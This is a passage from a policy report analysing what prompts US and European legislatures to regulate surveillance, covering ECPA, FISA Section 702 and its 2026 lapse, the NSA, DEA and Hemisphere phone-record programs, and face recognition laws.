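The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 was not prompted by a scandal like Watergate. Title III protected only communications that a listener could hear, which left out email and data sent between computers, and its protection of mobile phone calls was uncertain. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had pointed out these gaps in a 1985 report. Companies selling the new services worried that customers would not trust them. *Miller* also suggested that messages stored on a company's computer might have no constitutional protection.

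Industry groups and the ACLU worked on the bill together and negotiated with the Justice Department, and both chambers passed it by voice vote. It extended the wiretap rules to electronic messages and required a warrant for email that a provider had stored for 180 days or less. For older email, police needed only a subpoena or a lesser court order. The Justice Department's gains included more crimes for which it could seek a wiretap and, in some cases, orders that followed a suspect from phone to phone.

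This law is the strongest evidence for Kerr's view that legislatures can act early, since few Americans had email in 1986. It also shows that Regan's pattern of long delay and dilution depends on who opposes the legislation. Here the businesses that ran the technology wanted privacy rules, and only the government had reason to resist.

The same law also shows how a quiet statute can become outdated. Its 180-day rule soon made little sense because people began to keep email for years. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant for email of any age, but the bill died in the Senate. Senators could ignore it because no one would have lost or gained any powers if they did nothing.

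### 2005: an exposure that ended in an authorizing law

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without FISA court orders. *The New York Times* exposed this part of the secret Stellarwind program in December 2005. The disclosure was both a leak and a scandal by the definitions used here, and there was a strong case that officials had broken a specific criminal statute.

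Hearings and lawsuits followed. Many of the suits were against phone companies that had helped. In January 2007 the administration moved the surveillance under FISC orders, but that spring one of the court's judges rejected the broad legal theory behind them. Officials told Congress that they were losing intelligence. Congress responded in August 2007 with the Protect America Act, which allowed much of the surveillance until it expired in February 2008. In July Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which contains Section 702 and gave the phone companies immunity from the lawsuits.

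The scandal led to a 2008 law that codified parts of the once-secret program, according to Defense One's *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday* (2026). Even Citizens for Renewing America, an advocacy group highly critical of the FISA court, describes the same sequence in its *Fact Sheet* (2021), with a warrantless program followed by a vigorous debate over its legality and then legislation to authorize and govern it. The law did add one significant restriction, requiring the government to get court orders before targeting Americans abroad.

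The exposures of the 1970s led to a law restricting surveillance, while the exposure of 2005 led mostly to a law authorizing it. Fear of terrorism must have been part of the reason. Victims mattered too, since the Church Committee could name Martin Luther King, while almost nobody in 2005 could prove that the NSA had listened to them. Another, simpler reason is that critics in 1975 needed a new statute because none covered intelligence wiretaps. By 2005 FISA covered them, and critics could have been satisfied if the government had obeyed it. Those who most needed a new law in 2005 were the officials and companies whose conduct was in legal doubt.

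### How an expiry date forces a debate

Unlike an ordinary wiretap order, Section 702 lets agencies choose individual targets without a judge approving each one. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification to the FISC for approval, describing the kinds of intelligence they want and the procedures they will follow. The targets must be foreigners whom the agencies reasonably believe to be abroad. American communications companies must hand over the targets' calls, emails and messages. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news digest that draws on the government's statistics. When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies get that message too. Officials call this "incidental" collection, and the FBI can later search the results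 for an American's name or email address.

Congress enacted Section 702 with a sunset clause, which repeals the law on a set date unless Congress renews it. Normally, members who dislike a surveillance law have to get a bill through committee and both chambers and have the president sign it, and the law's defenders can win by keeping that bill off the schedule. When a repeal date approaches, the defenders are the ones who need a bill. Their opponents only have to withhold votes, so the defenders have to offer them concessions. Because the date is set years ahead, advocacy groups, journalists and committee staff can prepare for it.

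None of this requires a scandal or much public interest. Brookings' commentary on the 2026 renewal, *A key intelligence law expires in April*, observed that most Americans don't discuss surveillance law at the dinner table and that the Snowden disclosures of 2013 were probably the last time it was a national topic. Yet Bloomberg Government's *Embattled US Spy Law Up for Renewal Revives Call for Warrants* (2025) reported at the end of December, nearly four months before the deadline, that the renewal would revive demands for a warrant rule.

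An expiry date forces Congress to revisit a surveillance law, but not necessarily to restrict it. At the end of 2012 Congress extended Section 702 for five years without changing it. Snowden's leaks came less than six months later, and the later renewals were harder fought. The January 2018 renewal added a narrow court-order requirement for certain FBI criminal investigations. The 2024 renewal, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026), and lasted only two years. An amendment to require warrants for searches about Americans failed in the House that year on a 212–212 tie (Connecticut Public, 2026). It's hard to imagine that amendment getting a vote without a deadline. The leaks, and later evidence that the FBI had misused the data, probably explain why it came so close to passing.

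### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 law was due to expire in April 2026, and Congress first extended it to April 30. On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 to renew it, according to Rep. Jim Himes's office (2026). The two chambers could not agree on a final version, so they extended the law again, to June 12. In return, some senators got a promise that the government would review a secret FISC opinion for release.

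By early June there were signs of a deal on a three-year extension with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement. Then President Donald Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies said they would not renew the law with Pulte in that job, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). A procedural vote failed in the Senate on June 5, when seven Republicans joined Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On June 11 a short extension, which needed a two-thirds majority, failed in the House, 198 to 218.

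Only seven Democrats voted for that extension (DeCamp, *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*, 2026). The 2024 renewal won 147 House Democratic votes, according to a fact sheet from the House Intelligence Committee Democrats. The votes aren't strictly comparable, since the 2024 bill contained reforms and the 2026 one did not, but the drop is too large for that to be the whole explanation. Democratic leaders cited both the lack of reform and Pulte's lack of national security experience (Rep. Katherine Clark's office, *Statement from House Democratic Leadership and Ranking Members Himes and Raskin*, 2026). Nineteen Republicans also voted no, and Representative Thomas Massie said they wanted a warrant requirement. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames Trump's attempt to tie the renewal to a voting bill.

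Congress voted on surveillance in June 2026 because of the deadline, but a dispute over one appointment strongly influenced the result.

Section 702 lapsed at the end of June 12. Congress had missed a deadline once before, in 2024, but only briefly, while the Senate finished voting. This time the repeal took effect, and it also covered the neighboring sections on Americans abroad. Collection continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that under transition rules, orders already in force stay valid until they expire. In March, the FISC had approved the current certification, which allows collection until March 17, 2027.

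This had a precedent in 2008, when the Protect America Act expired and Yahoo refused to comply with an order issued under it. The FISC ruled that the order was still valid, and Congress later strengthened the transition rule, according to a Brennan Center briefing. A company now risks a fine of $250,000 a day if it refuses. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could avoid.

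The transition rule removes much of the pressure to renew the law before it expires. Members could let it expire in June knowing that little would change for nine months. The March 2027 deadline matters more, because after it the government would generally need an individual court order, with probable cause, for each of the program's roughly 350,000 targets.

### The warrant rule and the state of renewal

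The main dispute is over searches. Reformers want the government to get a warrant before it searches communications collected from foreigners abroad for a particular American's messages. Nobody in the mainstream of the debate proposes requiring warrants for the collection itself.

Critics of Section 702 base their case largely on past misuse. The Brennan Center lists improper searches for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. It also argues that searching the collected data for Americans' messages gets around the Fourth Amendment, because the government cannot lawfully target Americans under Section 702. Many of these searches became public through declassified court opinions and government reports, whereas the 2005 revelations came from leaks.

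Opponents of a warrant requirement reply that a query is not a new search. *Section 702*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the government does not need a warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as a tax investigator does not need one to look at a return the suspect has filed. It also notes that the FISC has four times declined to treat an FBI query as a separate Fourth Amendment event. Officials add that a warrant step would slow urgent work, and that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702.

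The analogy with tax returns is weaker than it looks, because a taxpayer sends the return to the government, whereas an American who emails a foreign target sends the government nothing. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal trial court became the first court to hold that the Fourth Amendment can require a warrant for these searches. An appeal was pending when the Congressional Research Service described the case in March 2026. If the defendant wins on appeal, the government could need a statute, as it did after *Berger*.

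FBI searches for Americans' information fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The government's report calls the rise slight, although it is about 34 percent. Supporters of the program can say that the 2024 reforms worked and a warrant rule is unnecessary. Reformers can answer that asking a judge would not be much of a burden with only a few thousand searches a year. I doubt these figures support the claim that warrants would be unworkable, unless a large share of the remaining searches are emergencies, and most proposals exempt those. In April Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a defender of the program, proposed a compromise that would let the FBI run a search but require a court order before it could see the results, with exceptions for urgent threats (Rep. Jim Himes's office).

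By early December 2026 Congress had still not renewed the law. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, and some supporters of Section 702 want to act before the new members arrive. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Congress used the same bill in December 2023 to extend the law by four months. Himes has argued for finishing before January because "it's going to be a very different 702" after that. Senator Ron Wyden, the program's best-known critic, says in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he has never felt so close to real reform.

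Demand Progress, an advocacy group, and 26 other organizations wrote to congressional leaders on November 12 to oppose including Section 702 in the defense bill. In the group's *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), a Demand Progress adviser cited the public outcry over Flock's plate readers as proof that Americans don't want mass surveillance, using anger about one technology to argue about another. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether the bill would include Section 702.

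The fight over timing shows that a sunset gives leverage to whichever side expects to be stronger when the law expires. Supporters of the law want a vote during the lame-duck session, while reformers would rather wait for a more favorable Congress.

### What moved Congress

Few people are ever the target of an ordinary wiretap. Federal and state judges authorized 4,148 in 2015, about one for every 77,000 residents, and refused none, according to The Washington Times (2016). In 2005 they authorized 1,773 and refused one, according to U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2005*. The average tap that year ran for 43 days and picked up 107 people, so all the taps together caught at most about 190,000 people, less than 0.1 percent of the population. Authorized taps fell by 24 percent in 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026).

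These counts are too low because prosecutors often report late or not at all. The total for 2008 was first reported as 1,891 and later rose to 2,632, according to IVN, a news site. In 2024, judges reported 558 wiretaps for which U.S. Courts received no matching data from prosecutors. Even if the true figures were double the published ones, Section 702, which requires no individual court order, would still have dozens of times more targets. The count of orders also excludes FISA surveillance.

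So the strictest rules apply to the technique that reaches the fewest people. This is evidence against scale as a trigger for legislative scrutiny, although the numbers are small partly because the law is strict.

| Law or decision | Scandal or leak | Public salience | Court ruling beforehand | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1934, Communications Act | None important | Low | *Olmstead*, six years earlier | None | Restricting, largely through *Nardone* |
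| 1968, Title III | Minor, in Senate hearings | High for crime, low for wiretaps | *Berger* and *Katz*, the year before | None | Restricting and authorizing |
| 1978, FISA | Major | High | *Keith*, six years earlier | None | Mostly restricting |
| 1986, Electronic Communications Privacy Act | None | Low | *Miller* and *Smith*, seven to ten years earlier | None | Mostly restricting |
| 2008, FISA Amendments Act | Major, in 2005 | High at first | Secret FISC ruling in 2007 | Protect America Act had expired | Mostly authorizing |
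| 2024, renewal of Section 702 | Misuse of FBI searches | Low | None decisive | April 2024 | Authorizing, with new limits |
| 2026, lapse of Section 702 | Quarrel over Pulte | Low | *Hasbajrami*, on appeal | April, then June 2026 | Repeal, though collection continues |

Scandal had its strongest effect in the 1970s, when it led to a real restriction, but its record is otherwise mixed. Senator Long's hearings led to no law of their own, and the 2005 exposure led to a law the agencies wanted. Leaks are hard to separate from scandals here because the big intelligence scandals began with leaks. Most members of Congress clearly learned something new from the leaks of 1974 and 2005, but the leaks did not determine how they responded.

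Salience seems to have mattered less than Culpepper or Johnson would predict. The 1934 and 1986 laws restricted surveillance but passed with little public attention. Public concern was high in 1968, but it was about crime, and it pushed Congress toward giving the police more power. Culpepper's theory fits the 2008 law in one respect, since phone companies with a lot at stake got the immunity they wanted, though during a loud debate rather than a quiet one.

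Legislation came soon after court rulings more often than it came soon after scandals. Rulings seem to prompt legislation when they take a power away from the government. After *Olmstead* left agents free to tap, Congress took 40 years to write a proper wiretap law. It wrote one within a year of *Berger* and *Katz*, which made most existing taps unlawful. The FISC ruling of 2007 had a similar effect within months. *Miller* and *Smith* are the exceptions, because they left the government's powers intact and Congress eventually legislated anyway, though in 1986 an industry also wanted protection for its customers.

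An expiry date works much like an adverse ruling. In both cases, an agency will lose powers it wants to keep unless Congress acts, so the agency's allies raise the subject themselves. This may be the most useful finding from this case, but it rests on a handful of laws about one technology, and most of them had several triggers at once.

Deadlines cannot explain why Congress passes its first law on a technology, because a sunset clause has to be part of a statute. The bulk collection of phone records depended on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which had a sunset clause. Police use of plate readers and face recognition has no federal statute behind it that could expire.

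## Bulk phone records: one program legislated, another left alone

In 2013 Americans learned of two ways their government could search phone records on a vast scale. Snowden exposed the NSA's database in June, and in September newspapers reported on Hemisphere, a service that AT&T ran for the DEA and other police agencies. Congress has never passed a law on Hemisphere. The DEA had also built its own bulk database in the early 1990s, which ended in the summer of 2013, before the public knew it existed. All three programs relied on the same kind of metadata, which makes them unusually easy to compare, although three cases can't settle much on their own.

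### The NSA program under Section 215

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 let the FBI ask the FISC to order a company to hand over business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The NSA had been collecting phone records in bulk since October 2001 on President Bush's authority alone, as part of Stellarwind. In 2006 the court began accepting the government's argument that Section 215 permitted the bulk collection, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency. The government argued that the whole database was relevant because nobody could tell in advance which calls would matter.

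The court renewed its orders about every 90 days. Each day the companies sent the NSA nearly all their call records, without names or content, and the agency kept them for five years. In 2012, analysts began their searches from fewer than 300 phone numbers, called seeds. If each phone had 75 contacts, following contacts three hops out from 300 seeds could reach about 127 million numbers, though fewer in practice because contact lists overlap. The results went into a separate database that analysts could search again without having to show suspicion.

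*USA Today* reported the main facts of this in May 2006, citing unnamed sources and listing AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth as participants. The story drew attention for a few weeks, until Verizon and BellSouth denied taking part and the newspaper conceded that it could not confirm their role. The timing was also bad for reformers, because Congress had renewed Section 215 only two months earlier and it would not expire until the end of 2009.

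A few people in Congress knew more than the newspapers did. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019) reports that Congress had ordered reviews of the FBI's use of Section 215, and that classified parts of those reviews identified the NSA program. Very few people had clearance to read them. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that the public would be angry to learn how the government interpreted the PATRIOT Act, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining why. Routine inspection had found the program, but nothing came of the finding, much as Grossman and Simon would have predicted.

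On June 5, 2013, *The Guardian* published a FISC order that Snowden had copied. It required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over all its customers' call records every day. Companies could not deny this the way they had denied the 2006 story, because the order carried a judge's signature. The order also embarrassed James Clapper, the director of national intelligence. At an open hearing in March, Wyden had asked him whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper had said no.

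Reform still took two years. In July 2013 the House rejected an amendment to defund the program, 217 to 205. That December, President Barack Obama's review group concluded that the program "was not essential to preventing attacks", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. PCLOB found in 2014 that Section 215 did not authorize the program. A reform bill failed in the Senate that November, two votes short of the 60 it needed.

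The deadlock broke in the spring of 2015. Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, and on May 7 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the section had never authorized bulk collection. The program's supporters wanted a simple renewal, but after the ruling that might not have saved it. The provision lapsed, and Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act a day later, on June 2.

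The act banned bulk collection under Section 215 by requiring the government to name a "specific selection term", such as a person or a phone number, in each request. The phone companies would keep the records. The NSA would need the court's approval for each seed and could receive records up to two hops away. The act also let outside lawyers argue before the FISC in important cases. It mainly restricted surveillance, but it also gave the new system the clear legal basis the old one had lacked.

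### What the new system cost and produced

The NSA received more than 151 million call records under the new system in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, according to PCLOB. These totals include duplicates and business numbers used for marketing. The 2018 records involved more than 19 million phone numbers, but the agency had 11 targets that year, according to FCW, a trade publication on government technology. That is an average of about 1.7 million numbers per target. Two hops can reach that many people when a target has called a busy business line, because everyone else who called the line becomes a second-hop contact.

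The program produced little new intelligence. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020) summarizes the board's findings for 2015 to 2019. The NSA wrote 15 intelligence reports that cited the records, and only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. Agents vetted a person after one report and then dropped the matter, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The system cost at least $100 million. Two board members wrote in the board's report that "the game is not worth the candle", though they thought a metadata program without some of the act's limits might succeed.

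Phone companies also sent the NSA call records that it had no authority to receive, so in 2018 the agency deleted every call record it had received under the act. It suspended the program early in 2019. The Trump administration still asked Congress to renew the authority permanently, but senior leaders of both parties wanted to end the program, and Congress let the authority expire in March 2020 without having to pass a repeal. It is hard to say how much the act contributed to the program's failure, because there was also little evidence that the old program had been useful.

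### The DEA's own bulk collection

The DEA had done something similar for longer, and without court approval. It used administrative subpoenas, which an agency issues itself. A 1970 drug law allows the DEA to demand records that are "relevant or material" to a drug investigation. Attorney General William Barr approved the program in January 1992, and the agency collected records from 1993 until 2013, according to the Justice Department's inspector general. Phone companies handed over records of all calls from the United States to countries that the DEA linked to drugs. The list included as many as 116 countries, among them Canada and Mexico, according to The Intercept's account of a 2015 *USA Today* investigation.

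An agent who had a suspicious phone number sent it to a coordinator, who checked whether there was reasonable, articulable suspicion. The DEA then ran the number through its database, which kept records for two years. The agency told Congress and the Justice Department that it could audit every search, but it never did. Some searches had nothing to do with drugs. One helped investigators in a case about violating the trade embargo on Iran.

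Government lawyers saw the legal problem early. In 1999 the FBI's general counsel called the subpoenas "legally defensible" but "founded on uncertain legal ground". In 2005 lawyers in the Justice Department's Criminal Division objected when the DEA proposed to collect money-transfer records the same way. They warned that the courts, and possibly Congress, might respond by limiting the DEA's subpoena power. Congress had already limited the Internal Revenue Service's power after a 1975 Supreme Court case about a tax summons. The DEA dropped the proposal but kept collecting phone records.

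Congress barely oversaw the program. Available records show that the DEA briefed only four members in 1996 and 1997, and then none until committee hearings in 2007. The agency also avoided the courts by choosing not to sue companies that refused its subpoenas, to protect "the security of the program". Participating companies had agreed beforehand to cooperate, and the DEA paid their costs, according to the Washington Examiner's *DEA surveillance program shows why Congress may ‘go slow’ on FISA renewal* (2024).

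The Snowden leak ended the program within two months, before newspapers had discovered it. DEA managers met to discuss what the leak meant for them, and the Justice Department suspended the collection on August 5, 2013. The inspector general found no document explaining the suspension, but thought the reasons probably included doubts about legal authority and the controversy over the NSA. In September, the DEA asked to restart the program. Department lawyers replied in March 2014 with more than 30 questions. The DEA answered them only in part and withdrew its request that August.

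Its replacement closely resembles the system that Congress would design for the NSA a year later. The DEA sends companies lists of specific numbers, and the companies search their own records. Officials made this change without a new statute. The old program had already ended when *USA Today* described it in April 2015, so there was nothing left for a law to stop. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, sued the day after the story, asking a court to declare the collection unlawful.

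For much of the inquiry, the DEA withheld or delayed documents that the inspector general had a right to see. Conflicts like this one contributed to the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016, which gave inspectors general stronger access to agency files but did not limit the collection of phone records.

### Hemisphere

The government does not hold the Hemisphere database. AT&T developed the service on its own initiative and offered it to police in 2007 through High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas (HIDTA), a federal grant program funded by the White House drug policy office. The DEA became the largest user, and the FBI, Homeland Security and local officers also took part.

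An investigator sends a subpoena naming a phone number, and an AT&T analyst searches the company's records for that number. The basic report lists the number's calls, usually for the past 90 days, and sometimes the city or state of a mobile phone. Advanced searches can identify the new phone of someone who has discarded the old one, or list the calls of everyone the target spoke to. AT&T returns results in about 48 hours, whereas other carriers take one to three months. Because most calls pass through AT&T's switches, the records also cover customers of other companies.

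Participants learned not to cite Hemisphere in official files or court documents, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. To hide where a lead came from, they send a new subpoena to the target's own phone company for the same calls, a form of parallel construction. The inspector general found nothing inherently wrong with recreating evidence this way, but objected to instructions in DEA training material for agents not to share some results with prosecutors.

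*The New York Times* exposed Hemisphere in September 2013 using government slides. Senator Wyden (2023) wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland that, according to the slides, AT&T's records went back to 1987 and grew by four billion a day. A local police agency had apparently released the slides in response to a public records request, which was lawful and therefore not a leak by the definitions used here.

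The White House stopped its funding that year, but some regional offices paid AT&T directly. Hemisphere was renamed Data Analytical Services. White House money resumed in 2017 under President Trump, and according to Wyden it paused in 2021 under President Biden and restarted in 2022. However, the funding table attached to Wyden's letter shows that money left over from 2020 paid for the service in 2021. The awards in that table total only about $6.2 million from 2009 to 2022, and budget committees rarely take an interest in sums that small. Paying through a regional grant also let the program skip the privacy assessment that a federal agency would have had to carry out and publish.

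Officials at the Houston HIDTA, which manages the contract, told Wyden's staff that any police force in the country can request a search, even in cases that don't involve drugs. This contradicts the White House paper, which describes routine audits that keep the service "strictly limited" to drug cases. Federal agencies need only a subpoena, and so do state police, except in California and Texas, where state law requires a court order.

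Insiders had objected to Hemisphere long before 2013. The Intercept's *DEA Insiders Warned About Legality of Phone Tracking Program* describes four occasions on which government officials questioned its legality, beginning in 2007. In 2008 the DEA issued guidelines that required a new subpoena for each number found in earlier results, but the inspector general found no evidence that the guidelines reached many users below field management. The FBI suspended its use of the program for months in August 2010 and later resumed it with limits on what agents could request.

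The public could not read most of this until March 2025. The DEA had argued that Hemisphere did not belong in the inspector general's report, and had blacked out most of that chapter before publication in 2019. A fuller version came out after a records appeal by the Cato Institute and pressure from Wyden and Representative Andy Biggs. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would require a judge's review of such searches, according to EPIC's *Sen. Wyden Reveals New Details about the Massive Hemisphere Surveillance Program* (2023), but Congress has not passed it. The Biden administration told Wyden's office in September 2024 that it had stopped funding the program. That decision was again left to officials, who had stopped the funding once before and then restarted it.

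### Which differences could explain the outcome

| | NSA, Section 215 | DEA bulk program | Hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Classified | "Law enforcement sensitive", not classified | "Law enforcement sensitive", not classified |
| Exposure | June 2013, by leak | 2015, after it had ended | September 2013, from released slides |
| People covered | Most callers on several large networks | Nearly everyone who called up to 116 countries | Anyone whose call crossed AT&T's network |
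| Named official | James Clapper, who had denied it to Congress | William Barr, who approved it | None prominent |
| Court ruling on legality | Unlawful, May 2015 | None | None known |
| Document trail | Signed court order and many internal files | Blacked-out report in 2019 | Slides in 2013, fuller report in 2025 |
| Who held the records | The NSA until 2015, then phone companies | The DEA | AT&T |
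| Legal deadline | June 1, 2015 | None | None |
| Outcome | Restricting law in 2015 | Stopped by the Justice Department in 2013 | No law |

Scale cannot explain why Congress legislated on the NSA program and left Hemisphere alone. Hemisphere drew on more than 25 years of records when it became public, compared with five for the NSA program, and it could sometimes show where a phone had been. EPIC, a privacy group that sued for Hemisphere documents, describes it as broader than the NSA program. The two databases were never measured in the same way, but Hemisphere was large by any reading of the numbers.

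Timing doesn't explain the difference well either. The *Times* story ran three months after Snowden's first disclosure, when Congress was already writing bills on phone records. In Kingdon's framework, that would be an open policy window. The NSA story may have drawn attention away from Hemisphere, but lawmakers could have added a paragraph on Hemisphere to a bill that dealt with the same data. The programs also differed little in secrecy, since each agency hid its own for years. The NSA's was classified, which probably made its exposure more dramatic.

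Clapper's answer helped reformers by giving them a simple story about a named official misleading Congress. The DEA program also had a named official. William Barr, who approved it as attorney general in 1992, was attorney general again when the inspector general's report came out in 2019, but no legislation followed. The program had ended nearly six years earlier, so this is weak evidence that named officials don't matter.

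Documentary proof probably mattered more. The NSA program's scale and secrecy hardly changed between 2006 and 2013, but the evidence did. Companies could deny the 2006 story, which relied on unnamed sources, but not the signed order that emerged in 2013. Hemisphere's slides were also authentic, and the Justice Department did not dispute them. It argued that the program was no different from sending subpoenas to individual phone companies, a common practice under the third-party doctrine. So documents seem necessary to force an admission, but they don't create pressure for a law if officials can describe what the documents show as routine.

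That defense was easier to make because AT&T held the records. Critics of the NSA objected above all to a government database of everyone's calls, and Obama and Congress responded by leaving the records with the phone companies. Hemisphere already worked that way, so anyone satisfied with the USA FREEDOM Act's design would have found it awkward to object to AT&T searching its own files, even though the NSA needed a judge's approval for each seed and a DEA agent needed only a supervisor's signature.

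The clearest differences between the NSA program and the others are the court ruling and the deadline. *ACLU v. Clapper* reached a judgment because a document Snowden leaked proved that the phone company was handing over the ACLU's records. A defendant caught through Hemisphere would normally never learn that it had been used, and so would have nothing to challenge. The DEA's subpoena power, unlike Section 215, is permanent, so its supporters never had to ask Congress to renew it.

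The ruling and the deadline came within four weeks of each other, so this case can't show which mattered more. It does suggest that the leak alone was not enough, since two years of heavy coverage, two critical official reviews and a close House vote had not produced a law. The deadline was not enough without the leak either, because Congress had renewed Section 215 several times before 2013 without ending bulk collection.

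### The Snowden paradox

In France, by contrast, the leak promised to rein in surveillance but helped produce laws that authorized it (Tréguer, 2017). *Intelligence Reform and the Snowden Paradox* explains that the leak exposed secret practices to lawsuits, which strengthened the case for legalizing them.

France's foreign intelligence agency, the DGSE, began tapping undersea internet cables in 2008. President Nicolas Sarkozy agreed to give the agency €700 million and more than 600 new staff over five years. The tapping relied on a stretched reading of a 1991 law written for telephone wiretaps, and officials worried that the European Court of Human Rights would rule against France, as it had before that law. In May 2013, two weeks before Snowden's first disclosure, the legislator Jean-Jacques Urvoas published a report that warned of this risk and called for a new statute.

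Snowden's documents increased the risk of litigation, but they also alerted French privacy groups, which had paid little attention to internet surveillance until then. Ministers denied that France did what the NSA did. The government got a partial law on metadata through in late 2013, met late resistance, and then slowed down. After the terrorist attacks in Paris in January 2015, it brought the full bill forward under a fast-track procedure. The National Assembly passed it in June by 438 votes to 86, and the Senate by 252 to 67.

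The 2015 Intelligence Act legalized the cable tapping. It also allowed "black boxes", devices on communications networks that scan internet traffic for signs of terrorism. Before the prime minister authorizes domestic surveillance, an oversight commission has 24 hours to give an opinion, which the prime minister may ignore. Opponents won some safeguards and blocked amendments that would have gone further. In this report's terms, the act is an authorizing law with safeguards.

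Tréguer's evidence supports a narrower claim than the name "paradox" suggests. By Tréguer's account, the government had planned to legislate since 2008, and the leak at first delayed the bill by making it politically risky. The attacks did more than the leak to secure the votes. Tréguer also worked among the French campaigners the article describes, so the account is detailed but clearly sympathetic to them. Still, it explains why governments themselves may want a law after an exposure, which a simple scandal theory does not.

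Britain fits the pattern in some ways better than France. Snowden's documents showed that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, was intercepting traffic from fiber-optic cables in bulk. Campaign groups took the government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court for complaints about surveillance. The tribunal ruled in 2015 that GCHQ's access to some NSA data had been unlawful until the government published the rules, and in 2016 that the intelligence services' bulk collection of British phone records had been unlawful until the government admitted it. Lawmakers also faced a deadline, because a stopgap law on keeping communications data was due to expire at the end of 2016.

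Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act that November. It gave bulk interception, bulk collection of communications records and bulk hacking an explicit legal basis. It also restricted the agencies, because ministers now need a senior judge's approval for warrants to use these powers, which British law had not required before.

Britain faced a leak, adverse rulings and an expiring law, as the United States had a year earlier, but it kept its bulk collection. The judges' objections may partly explain why. The American court said that Congress had never authorized the program, and by then official reviewers doubted that it was useful. European human rights law first requires surveillance to have a clear and public legal basis, and a government can meet that requirement by writing one.

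## Face recognition: local bans and stalled national bills

Congress has never passed a law on how police use face recognition, although the technology has met nearly all the conditions that should lead to legislation under theories of scandal and salience. Newspapers exposed secret uses, researchers measured the errors, and the press named innocent people whom police had arrested. San Francisco banned police use in 2019, and other cities followed. Members of Congress first introduced a federal moratorium bill in 2020 and did so for the fourth time in September 2026.

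### From the Super Bowl to the traffic stop

In January 2001, police in Tampa, Florida, scanned the faces of people entering the Super Bowl without telling them. About 72,000 people attended (Time, *Welcome to the Snooper Bowl*). Software compared each face with a database of known criminals and suspected terrorists (Woodward 2001, *Super Bowl Surveillance*). The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported 19 matches, none involving a serious criminal.

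A local newspaper broke the story, and it became national news. Woodward, writing for the research organization RAND, thought the scan was almost certainly constitutional because people constantly show their faces in public. He proposed rules on who could go on a watch list and how long police could keep data. Congress enacted no such rules. It had legislated on biometrics (identifying people by their physical features) the year before, but only to put the Army in charge of the Defense Department's programs.

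That June, Tampa police began scanning pedestrians in Ybor City, a nightlife district. The ACLU obtained the operators' logs under Florida's open-records law. *Drawing a Blank* (Stanley and Steinhardt, 2002) reports that on the four days with entries, the software flagged 14 possible matches, all of them wrong. In two cases, the person scanned was not the same sex as the person in the database. Operators had to zoom in on each face by hand, and one night they captured 457 faces in a district that drew an estimated 125,000 visitors on a typical Friday.

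In July 2001 Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader in the House, joined the ACLU in a statement against this kind of surveillance. The September 11 attacks came two months later, and several airports were soon installing face recognition to look for terrorists. Tampa gave up its street system in 2003, and the ACLU quoted the police as saying that the system had "proven not to have any benefit to us".

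Face recognition later returned to Tampa in a less conspicuous form. By 2010 police there were photographing people at traffic stops and comparing the pictures with 7.5 million mug shots, according to IAPP (2010), an association of privacy professionals. They had made more than 500 arrests that way. This routine use attracted little notice, whereas the earlier scans, a novel use at a famous event, had caused an outcry without leading to any arrests.

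### An early law in Illinois

Illinois passed the most powerful American law on biometrics in 2008, when few people had heard of the issue. Pay By Touch, a company that let grocery shoppers pay with a fingerprint, had gone bankrupt, and people worried that its creditors would sell the fingerprints. The Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to give written notice and get written consent before they collect someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of face geometry, and forbids them to sell this data. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one.

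Hardly anyone used the right to sue until 2015, when lawyers began filing class actions over software that tagged faces in online photographs. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, a case about an amusement park that took a teenager's thumbprint, that plaintiffs did not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a case under the law.

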